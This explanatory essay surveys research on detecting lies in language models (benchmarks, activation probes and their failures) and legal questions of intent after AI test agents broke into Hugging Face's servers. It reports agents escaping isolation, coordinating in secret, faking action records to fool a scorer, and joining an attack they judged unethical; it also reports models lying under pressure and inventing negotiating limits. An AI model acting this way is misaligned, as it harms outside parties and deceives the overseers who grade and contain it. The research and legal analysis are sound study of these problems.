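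The researchers got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it admit otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which suggests that it was not just following instructions. They conclude that the first prompt seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

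von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid the difficulty by stipulation. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. A model that plays a flat-earther because a user asked it to is then lying. They defend this on grounds of safety, since readers meet the same falsehood whatever produced it. That is a sensible rule for a filter, but it would be a poor one for judging culpability, because it would make every villain in a play a liar.

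### Separating honesty from accuracy

Many tests of "honesty" check whether a model's answers are true, so a model can improve its score by learning more facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead compares what a model says with what it believes. One of its propositions concerns the American poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose a model gives that figure when asked neutrally, but writes 4% when told to draft a flattering press release. Its belief is accurate, but its statement in the press release is dishonest. A model that sincerely put the rate at 4% both times would be honest but inaccurate.

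Ren and colleagues' benchmark has 1,500 examples. They ask each model for the fact in question three times without any pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. They also give the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the kinds of pressure, including pressure to invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and maintain an earlier falsehood. A second language model identifies what each answer commits the first model to, and a program compares the results. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time.

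In tests of 30 models, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46%, because many also dodged the question. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The honesty score is the share of examples in which a model did not lie, so a model that always dodged the question would get a perfect score. All of these models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

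Ren and colleagues then tried to remove the pressure on GPT-4o and asked it whether its earlier statements had been true. Its answers matched the researchers' verdicts 83.6% of the time, which is some evidence that the test identifies falsehoods the model can recognise.

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, is weaker evidence of lying than of willingness to write falsehoods on request. Their definition of a lie requires an intention to make someone believe it, but they rely on the scenarios to supply this intention and do not check for it. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK's prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use. The models mostly found them much less plausible than prompts from real applications, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The question itself may have made the models suspicious. But if a model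 takes a scenario for an exercise, MASK still usefully measures its willingness to write falsehoods, even if it is not trying to fool anyone.

### How a probe works

MASK measures how often a model contradicts itself under pressure, but it does not help a user judge whether a single answer is true. Researchers hope that probes will help with this. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to score each statement, and a higher score means the statement is more likely to be a lie.

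To train a lie-detection probe, researchers collect honest and dishonest statements from a model and record the numbers the model computes (its activations) at one layer, or stage, of its calculation. The probe learns which combination of these numbers best separates the honest statements from the dishonest ones. The researchers then choose a score above which the probe flags a statement, often setting it so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary harmless answers. Finally, they test the probe on statements it was not trained on.

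Suppose five lies in the test score 9, 8, 7, 4 and 3, and five honest answers score 6, 2, 2, 1 and 1. With a threshold of 5, the probe flags three of the five lies, a true positive rate of 60%. It also flags one of the five honest answers, a false positive rate of 20%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Here it is (60% + 80%) ÷ 2 = 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

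Another common measure, AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. In the example, the lie scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.92.

A probe's balanced accuracy can fall while its AUROC stays the same. If every score dropped by 5 points in a new setting, the probe would still rank the statements as well as before, so its AUROC would remain 0.92. But it would flag nothing until someone lowered the threshold, and its balanced accuracy would fall to 50%.

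### From prompted lies to trained ones

The best-known probes come from a 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), they trained the probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and on role-playing scenarios, then tested them in more realistic settings. In one, a model posing as a trading bot conceals insider trading from its manager. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share of deceptive answers caught was 73.2%.

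Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published later in 2025, varies both the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about. It includes some models prompted to lie and others trained to lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, the probes did little better than guessing in many of its settings.

Cooney and colleagues wanted to know whether the failures came from the probes or the test cases. A model trained to say that the sky is green might now believe it, or might produce the words automatically. They therefore trained 13 models to hide something and looked for evidence that each model believed what it denied. One set learned to treat the user as a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, such a model wrote *allée*, the feminine form. Of the two underlying models, one showed the hidden belief in 78% of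 new situations of this kind and the other in 60%.

The study compared these models with models prompted to lie about trivia. Its Apollo probe is a version of Goldowsky-Dill's method. The "did you lie?" probe reads the model's activations while it answers that question. The third method asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards each answer.

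| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers about three times in four (an AUROC of 0.75), but its threshold no longer separated them. A better threshold would recover some of the lost performance, but this AUROC is far too low to justify an accusation of lying.

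A fourth detector was a language model that read the reasoning each tested model wrote before answering. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues caution that this detector had an advantage, because they had used the same written reasoning to confirm the models' beliefs.

Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. It is unknown whether this holds for lies that models are trained to tell.

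### What a probe may be reading

A probe can do well in training by detecting something that merely accompanies lying. In many training sets, the label "deceptive" records only that the researcher told the model to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) works out how often such a label is right about whether the model lied. If the two instructions are equally common and the model lies at a rate of *d* under each,

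$$\text{share of correct labels} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right].$$

If responses are labelled as lies or honest answers according to the instruction the model was given, with equal numbers of each instruction, some labels may be wrong. A model that never lies when told to be honest, and lies 60% of the time when told to deceive, gives a label accuracy of ½(1 + 0.6) = 0.8, so one label in five is wrong. If the model always obeys, every label is right, but the instruction to deceive and the lie always occur together, so we can't tell from the data which of them the probe has learned to recognise.

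Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether lie-detection probes rely on cues in the prompt. They used 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in the character of one of 15 figures, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They placed true and false answers under the same prompt, so a probe could not succeed by using the prompt alone. Many of the eight existing probes they tried failed under this condition.

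Von Klinski and colleagues also built three tests in which the false answer had a property that they suspected probes were detecting instead of truth, and the true answer lacked it. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke this rule by using round brackets, "(13)", while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. In another, the false answer was the one the model was more likely to give, and in the third, it was the one privately believed by the character the model was playing. Every existing probe failed at least one test. They then trained a probe on elementary facts together with answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three. Because they had designed it with these failures in mind, its success doesn't show that it would pass tests based on properties nobody has thought of.

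Some probes fail because their training data is too narrow. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes with nearly perfect benchmark scores broke down when the test material changed, but that training on more varied writing styles brought the AUROC back to about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of material they were trained on. However, a probe trained on lies in a setting that reversed the usual expectation of honesty scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths and falsehoods. Guessing would score 0.5, so the probe largely confused the two. Probes trained on all the kinds of material together did well on all of them.

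These results suggest that models carry information about truth, perhaps in several forms, that a well-trained probe can find. But matching a probe to each type of deception has not solved the problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the probe designed for a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases.

The most favourable recent results still leave gaps. *Rift* (2026) reports that a detector built on Qwen also recognised deception in two unrelated families of models. The prompts asking for lies were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length. This rules out length as the explanation, but the detector could still be responding to the instruction to lie rather than to the lie itself. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.98 on politically motivated falsehoods for every model except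 the smallest, but 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception, because a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false, as Anthropic notes in its work on lie detection. Samuel Bronston concealed his Swiss bank account this way.

### The labelling problem

To test a lie detector for AI, we need statements that we already know to be lies. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has good enough examples of strategic deception, their main concern, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a statement as strategic deception, we have to know what the model believed and what it was aiming at, which is much of what the detector is supposed to reveal.

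A scale borrowed from research on animals distinguishes kinds of deception. A stick insect misleads birds just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any thought about what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player, and a detector that works on it may not work on a model that deceives by considering what others will think.

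We can distinguish the dog from the poker player by changing the situation. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit. This is close to the counterfactual test of intention, which requires holding the subject's beliefs fixed while the circumstances change. That is hard to do with a language model, because the new prompt may change its beliefs or cause it to play a role.

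An early version of one Liars' Bench dataset shows how a response can be mislabelled as a lie. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. When Smith and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma 3 27B, it often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It seems to have been looking for a way to refuse within the rules, since someone trying to deceive would not announce it. Without that explanation, a model that knew the answer and gave the wrong letter would look as if it were lying for a good reason.

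Animals are easier to interpret than chatbots because we have a fair idea of what they want. If a hungry dog walks past a covered bowl of food, it probably doesn't know the food is there. With a chatbot, we may know neither its aims nor its beliefs. If it tells a customer that overdrafts are free, it may believe this and be trying to help, or it may believe the opposite and be trying to win a sale, and either would explain the answer.

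Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could ignore the model's aims and look for any statement it believes to be false, as in Liars' Bench, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could use the model's written reasoning, which investigators also consult after an incident, to label lies. Every labelled lie would then be one that the model had spelled out, and the detector might learn to recognise the explicit reasoning instead of the lying. They could also train a model to hold a particular belief, but someone would still have to check that the training worked.

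Cooney and colleagues admit that their method is partly circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so their collection can contain only liars that somebody was able to catch. The French translation is a good way to catch a liar because it relies on how the model uses the information rather than what it says about it. Smith and colleagues also hope for better evidence from models that act, such as those that write and run code, because an action can contradict a statement more clearly than another statement can.

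### Whether missing feeling is an obstacle

Most of these difficulties are about evidence. Even if we learned that Gemini had vivid experiences, we would not know whether it believed it was Qwen, what the probe in the flat-earther case was measuring, or why Gemma chose the wrong letter.

A few of the difficulties concern how a model works rather than whether it feels anything. A model whose answers change with every prompt may have no settled belief for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues also imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies, an idea they take from Ned Block. Some of the replies might look like clever lies, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the rest. More evidence about such a system would show that it doesn't work in the way lying requires.

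Denying that a model without feelings can lie would change the labels but not the probe's readings, as with the polygraph and the duplicate. The bank would still want to know whether its chatbot had the right information about overdrafts when it gave the wrong answer, because better information would help with a mistake but not with a quasi-lie.

Feelings could still matter to lie detection because they can produce clues. Smith and colleagues note that interrogation works on people, to the extent it does, because lying tends to make them anxious. A language model may have no equivalent of anxiety, felt or unfelt, in which case a detector will need some other signal that reliably accompanies the model's lies.

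## Judging intent when an AI agent causes harm

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it run programs, visit websites and send messages. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and outside investigators used this record to find out why the agents had broken in. Prosecutors rarely have such a record for a human hacker, but they could not charge the agents, however clear the motive was.

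### Who can stand trial

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that American law treats an AI system as property, with no rights or duties, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Idaho and Utah expressly deny AI personhood by statute. A criminal court therefore has to decide which person's or company's state of mind counts.

Judging intent is easy when someone uses an AI agent to commit a crime. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, compares this to the English case of *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who did not know it was poisoned and passed it to their child. The child died, and Saunders was guilty of murder even though his wife had handed over the apple. Similarly, a person who orders an AI agent to break into a rival's computers is guilty whether or not the agent has a mind.

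Judging intent is harder when nobody ordered the crime. Suppose a company hired 700 people to take a security test, and they broke into another firm to find out how the company would grade the test. American courts could treat their intent as the company's own, as they can with a bank teller's, if the employees acted on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Employees who are cheating their employer may not meet the second condition. If the company used 700 AI agents instead, a court would have no employee's intent to attribute to the company.

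### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The instructions ruled out any other method. But the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete this way, though they did not intend this.

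OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack was driven mainly by an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

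### How investigators inferred a motive

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues instead think the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The evidence came mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. These show that within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They thought this was no use because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other attempts at the test, which might reveal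 how the scorer made its decisions.

The agents' actions support this explanation, even if one distrusts what they wrote. The agents could already produce the flags but still attacked Hugging Face, so by the counterfactual test of intention, the flags were not their goal. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's computers might also be connected to the software it had to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. The general fall in activity on 12 July is weaker evidence, because many agents stopped running at the same moment, probably for some outside reason.

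The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set it up to read their transcripts, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. That makes the break-in a mistake in Austin's sense, like aiming carefully at the wrong donkey and shooting it, rather than an accident. An investigator who considered only what would actually have helped the agents pass would have missed their motive.

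Wijk and colleagues also report that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, over 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused because it judged that what another agent was doing was malicious. Its refusal shows that such a judgment could guide a decision, at least in that agent. The other agents' reasons are less clear than they seem, because the agents were receiving requests from one another and may have treated these as instructions. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training the agents to collaborate in certain cases could explain this.

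### How certain the motive is

Wijk and colleagues write only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer, and they say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the researchers could not read them all. They had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. This publicly available model also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis contained errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better than they were. The researchers could not rule out that it had lied to them.

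The investigators could not question the research prototype that made up the other 95% or so. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without disclosing it. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents faked actions, apparently as small trials of a way to deceive the scorer.

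Written reasoning may also not show what caused an action, just as people sometimes invent reasons for what they did. The agents worked hard to fake records of their actions but made no apparent effort to fake their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone was recording its thoughts. This suggests that they did not write the reasoning to mislead a reader. It does not prove that the reasoning caused the attack, so evidence from their behaviour is still needed.

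Even if the agents intended the break-in and knew it was wrong, a prosecutor in a criminal case against OpenAI would still need to prove the state of mind of OpenAI or its staff.

### The difficulty of proving a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*, Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, points out that nothing indicates the companies told their agents to enter anyone else's network. He thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that runs it.

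Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department could use existing statutes against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". But this Act's offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. A company that carelessly let its agents escape may have been reckless about the damage without intending the access.

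The evidence about what OpenAI knew is mixed. According to Fortune, the activities that led to the break-in began in May. Wijk and colleagues report that on 26 June agents gained full control of an internal system that supplied them with software, where they were already leaving messages for one another. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of this system caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused several evaluations, worked on the weakness, switched to a fresh copy of the system and approved a restart on 7 July. By the following evening, the new agents were exchanging messages again.

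A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knew its agents were breaking out of their limits and ran the test anyway. OpenAI could answer that it had investigated the problem and thought it had fixed it, in which case it may have misjudged the risk without disregarding it. It could add that knowing agents have misused a company's own system is different from knowing that they may attack another company. That second defence will be weaker in future cases, because Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed similar incidents and a company that runs such a test now can hardly claim it was unaware of the danger.

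The federal government has so far concentrated on people who use AI to commit crimes on purpose. A White House executive order directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. Senator Josh Hawley, who has opened a congressional investigation, questioned FBI Director Kash Patel about the incidents. Patel suggested that the FBI would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. The FBI has not publicly announced any investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times. If Patel's focus becomes policy, it would not cover the Hugging Face case, because nobody has suggested that OpenAI built the agents to attack Hugging Face.

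Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares a company whose AI agent causes harm to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. The owner does not want the tiger to hurt anyone but is responsible because he knew it might. Nelson doubts that AI models are quite like tigers in unlocked cages, but the comparison is still useful because it bases responsibility on the owner's knowledge and precautions rather than the tiger's state of mind.

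### Objective standards for people

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin generalise this idea in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). According to Gervais and Nay in *The Phantom Agent*, they compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks for people. They say the law can deal with something that lacks intentions either by ascribing an intention to it or by holding people to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness.

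Under the second approach, a court in a civil case could ask whether a reasonable company would have given agents trained in hacking any route to the internet. The court would not need to know what anyone at OpenAI was thinking. A company would gain no legal advantage by replacing its human testers with software, because the court would ask the same question about both.

The agents at Hugging Face appear to pass the counterfactual test, so one could argue that AI agents do have intentions. This would not undermine the proposal, because a court could still judge OpenAI by what it should have done, even if the agents had intentions in the fullest sense.

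The approach works less well for serious crimes. A company that orders its agents to rob a competitor is much more to blame than one that fails to contain them, but both behave unreasonably. To distinguish between them, a court would have to go back to asking what people at the company intended and foresaw.

### Treating an agent's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay prefer something closer to the first approach. They regard intent as a tool that the law uses to allocate responsibility. On their view, a court should ask whether it has good reason to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and then attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind it. They list five factors:

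- how much the system decides for itself
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky or sensitive the setting is

Two experiments tested the first two factors. In the first, an agent had to build a working server with a login system while the researchers' software created problems, such as missing files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal. It hardly ever repeated a failed command, and usually tried another method. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of problem occurred together than when the problems were mild, apparently because it then abandoned its first approach altogether.

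Gervais and Nay say that courts infer purpose from this kind of persistence in people. But the experiment changed only the obstacles and did not test whether the agent would stop if someone else had already built the server. If the agent carried on anyway, it would be persistent, but it would be hard to say that its purpose was to have a server.

In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. One had instructions to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. All 100 negotiations ended in agreement. The agents invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions, which Gervais and Nay call strategic misrepresentation.

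An invented budget limit may be a lie, or the model may only have been playing the part of a buyer. Researchers could check whether it accepted a price above that limit. The difference may not matter much for a contract. Under American agency law, a company is generally bound by what its representative says within their authority, so the other side could hold the company responsible in either case.

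The experiments also need independent repetition, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed them, ran them and initially evaluated the results with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of how autonomous such systems have become, but Wijk and colleagues found that AI agents often make mistakes in this kind of analysis.

Two of the five factors, how hard the system's behavior is to explain and how sensitive its setting is, are not evidence of intention. A hospital program that gives wrong doses at random could meet both without aiming at anything. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors do not establish what is going on inside a system, and they include these two because victims may otherwise be unable to prove their case. That is a sensible reason to make a company pay compensation, but it makes "intentional" a misleading word for what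 the court has found.

In criminal law, they want courts to ask whether the people who decided to use the system consciously disregarded a serious risk, and not to find that the machine itself had a guilty mind. Experiments like theirs make it harder for a company to claim that it did not know how persistent its agents were. If a company deliberately avoided testing its agents, a court might treat that as wilful blindness. This argument does not fit the Hugging Face case very well, because the harm happened during a test.

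Gervais and Nay also suggest new endangerment offences for using AI systems in a way that creates an unjustifiable risk. As with drunk driving, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended a particular harm, or even that any harm occurred. Such an offence could apply to a company that ran agents like OpenAI's without adequate containment. Gervais and Nay warn that a broadly worded law could discourage useful work, and they think criminal law should be a last resort.

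### An agent's goals as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang also want to use an agent's behaviour to find out who is responsible. They suggest that courts treat an AI system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict results as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the care someone took. The court would then draw a diagram of who and what influenced the outcome, and use it to divide responsibility among developers, businesses and users.

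In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user asked for something lawful, and nobody can sue the agents. A court that followed the diagram backwards might find a relevant human decision, such as the developer's choice to reward the system for collecting as much data as possible, or a choice by the business running it to switch off a copyright filter.

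An agent's goal is good evidence of a person's intent only if that person chose the goal or was content with it. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to cheat on OpenAI's own test, using a method their instructions ruled out. If a court treated their goal as a proxy for OpenAI's intent, it would conclude that OpenAI wanted to deceive itself. The safety features would be much better evidence of OpenAI's intent, because people at OpenAI decided what the agents could reach and how closely to monitor them.

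### A score for intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves like something with intentions. Evaluators would give it a score from 0 to 4 on each of five features: purpose (*P*), foresight (*F*), volition (*V*), temporal commitment (*T*) and coherence (*C*). Volition means starting things without a prompt, and temporal commitment means keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions. The overall score is the average:

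$$\text{score} = \frac{P + F + V + T + C}{5}$$

The score places the system on one of five levels. A score below 1 is level 0, and level 3 runs from 3.0 up to 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical system drafting and revising contracts with little supervision would score about 3.0. They would then require a lawyer to approve its important clauses.

We can see a problem with the average by scoring two made-up systems.

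| | Purpose | Foresight | Volition | Temporal commitment | Coherence | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| System B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

System A reaches the higher level although it cannot foresee anything. In criminal law, persistence does not make up for a lack of foresight, because someone who did not foresee a death did not cause it knowingly or recklessly. A small disagreement between evaluators can also change a system's level. If one evaluator gave System B a 3 for coherence instead of a 2, its score would be 3.0 and it would move up to level 3.

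A court has to decide what a system was doing when it caused harm, and even a perfect score for its general abilities would not settle that. The same roofer could push a slate onto his enemy one day and have a tested slate break under him on another. His capacity to plan and foresee would be the same on both days, and so would his score. Similarly, the agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face might have scored the same as the agents that joined.

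Chiappetta and Mahari mainly want the score to help companies decide how much supervision a system needs, and it suits that purpose better. They mainly argue that developers choose many of the features that make a system persistent, such as how much it remembers and which tools it can use. For example, OpenAI let some of its agents run for several days, and shorter runs would have left the agents less time to organise. But Chiappetta and Mahari say that they have not yet validated the score, and that a system might behave differently during evaluation.

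### Counting the gaps in liability

Krook asks how often nobody would be liable for a crime involving an AI agent. He considers agents that can hire people online to do physical jobs, such as renting a van. He describes five scenarios and asks, mostly under English law, which of the user, the agent, the developer and the hired person would be liable in each. His answers for the humans and companies are as follows.

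| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime nobody asked for | No | No | Only if they knew |
| The user orders the crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Only if they knew |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Only if they knew |
| Several users give instructions | Depends on their intent | Unlikely | Only if they knew |
| Agents give instructions to other agents | Depends on their intent | Very unlikely | Only if they knew |

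There are 20 possible outcomes, counting those for the agent itself. Krook finds the party clearly liable in 1 and not liable in 9. In the other 10, liability depends on what the person knew or intended.

These figures overstate the gap, because five of the nine are the AI agent, which cannot be liable under present law. If a user orders a robbery and goes to prison for it, the crime is punished even though the agent is immune. An unidentified user is still guilty, just as an unknown burglar is, so that case is a problem for investigators. The first scenario is the real gap, because a crime could occur there without any person having a guilty mind. The Hugging Face case is close to it, except that OpenAI was both developer and user.

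Krook would fill the gap partly with strict liability, which does not require a guilty mind. Users would be liable for commonly known risks, and developers for serious harm to the public. This would produce more defendants, but it would give up the distinction between wrongdoing and accident that the mens rea requirement is meant to preserve. Strict liability is therefore easier to justify for fines than for prison.

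Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the Replika app that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that it was impressed. Chail later broke into royal grounds with a crossbow. Krook thinks a human who had encouraged him this way would probably be guilty as an accessory. But an accessory must intend to encourage the crime. A chatbot that praises almost anything may have treated the plan as part of a story, and its words alone do not show whether it intended to encourage a real crime.

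### What ordinary people think

Jurors may attribute a guilty mind to a machine even if the law does not. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 people a story about a human, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants attributed similar states of mind to all three and judged their acts similarly wrong. They tended not to say that the robot "knew" of the risk only metaphorically, even when given that option.

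The one difference was that participants blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it did not, whereas people usually blame someone more for a bad result. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants may have worried about letting the humans behind the robot escape blame. That worry would be reasonable in a trial of OpenAI. Defence lawyers could emphasise how cleverly the agents had planned and how well they understood that the attack was wrong, to persuade jurors that the agents were the real culprits.

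### Where experience enters

None of these proposals requires a court to decide whether an AI system feels anything. Gervais and Nay say their argument does not depend on the answer, and Chiappetta and Mahari define intentionality as a pattern of behaviour. Mukherjee and Chang assume that AI systems are not conscious, but their method would work the same way if that assumption were wrong. Proof that OpenAI's agents had felt excited when they found one another would not change what OpenAI knew on 7 July.

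The proposals assign guilt to human beings, whose experience nobody doubts, or to companies, so the agent's own experience is irrelevant. They leave open whether something that feels nothing could itself be guilty, and therefore support a functional account of guilt less than they may seem to.

These writers mention feeling only when they explain why they would not convict the agent. Gervais and Nay say that a machine cannot be "punished, deterred, or shamed". Krook says that AI agents have no empathy, guilt or remorse, and that punishing one would achieve little because a user could start another copy. Deterrence and copying depend on how the system works, and Arbel and colleagues think the law could deal with both by giving agents assets to lose. Shame and remorse may be different, because an agent, like a convicted bank, could put right what it had done without feeling either.
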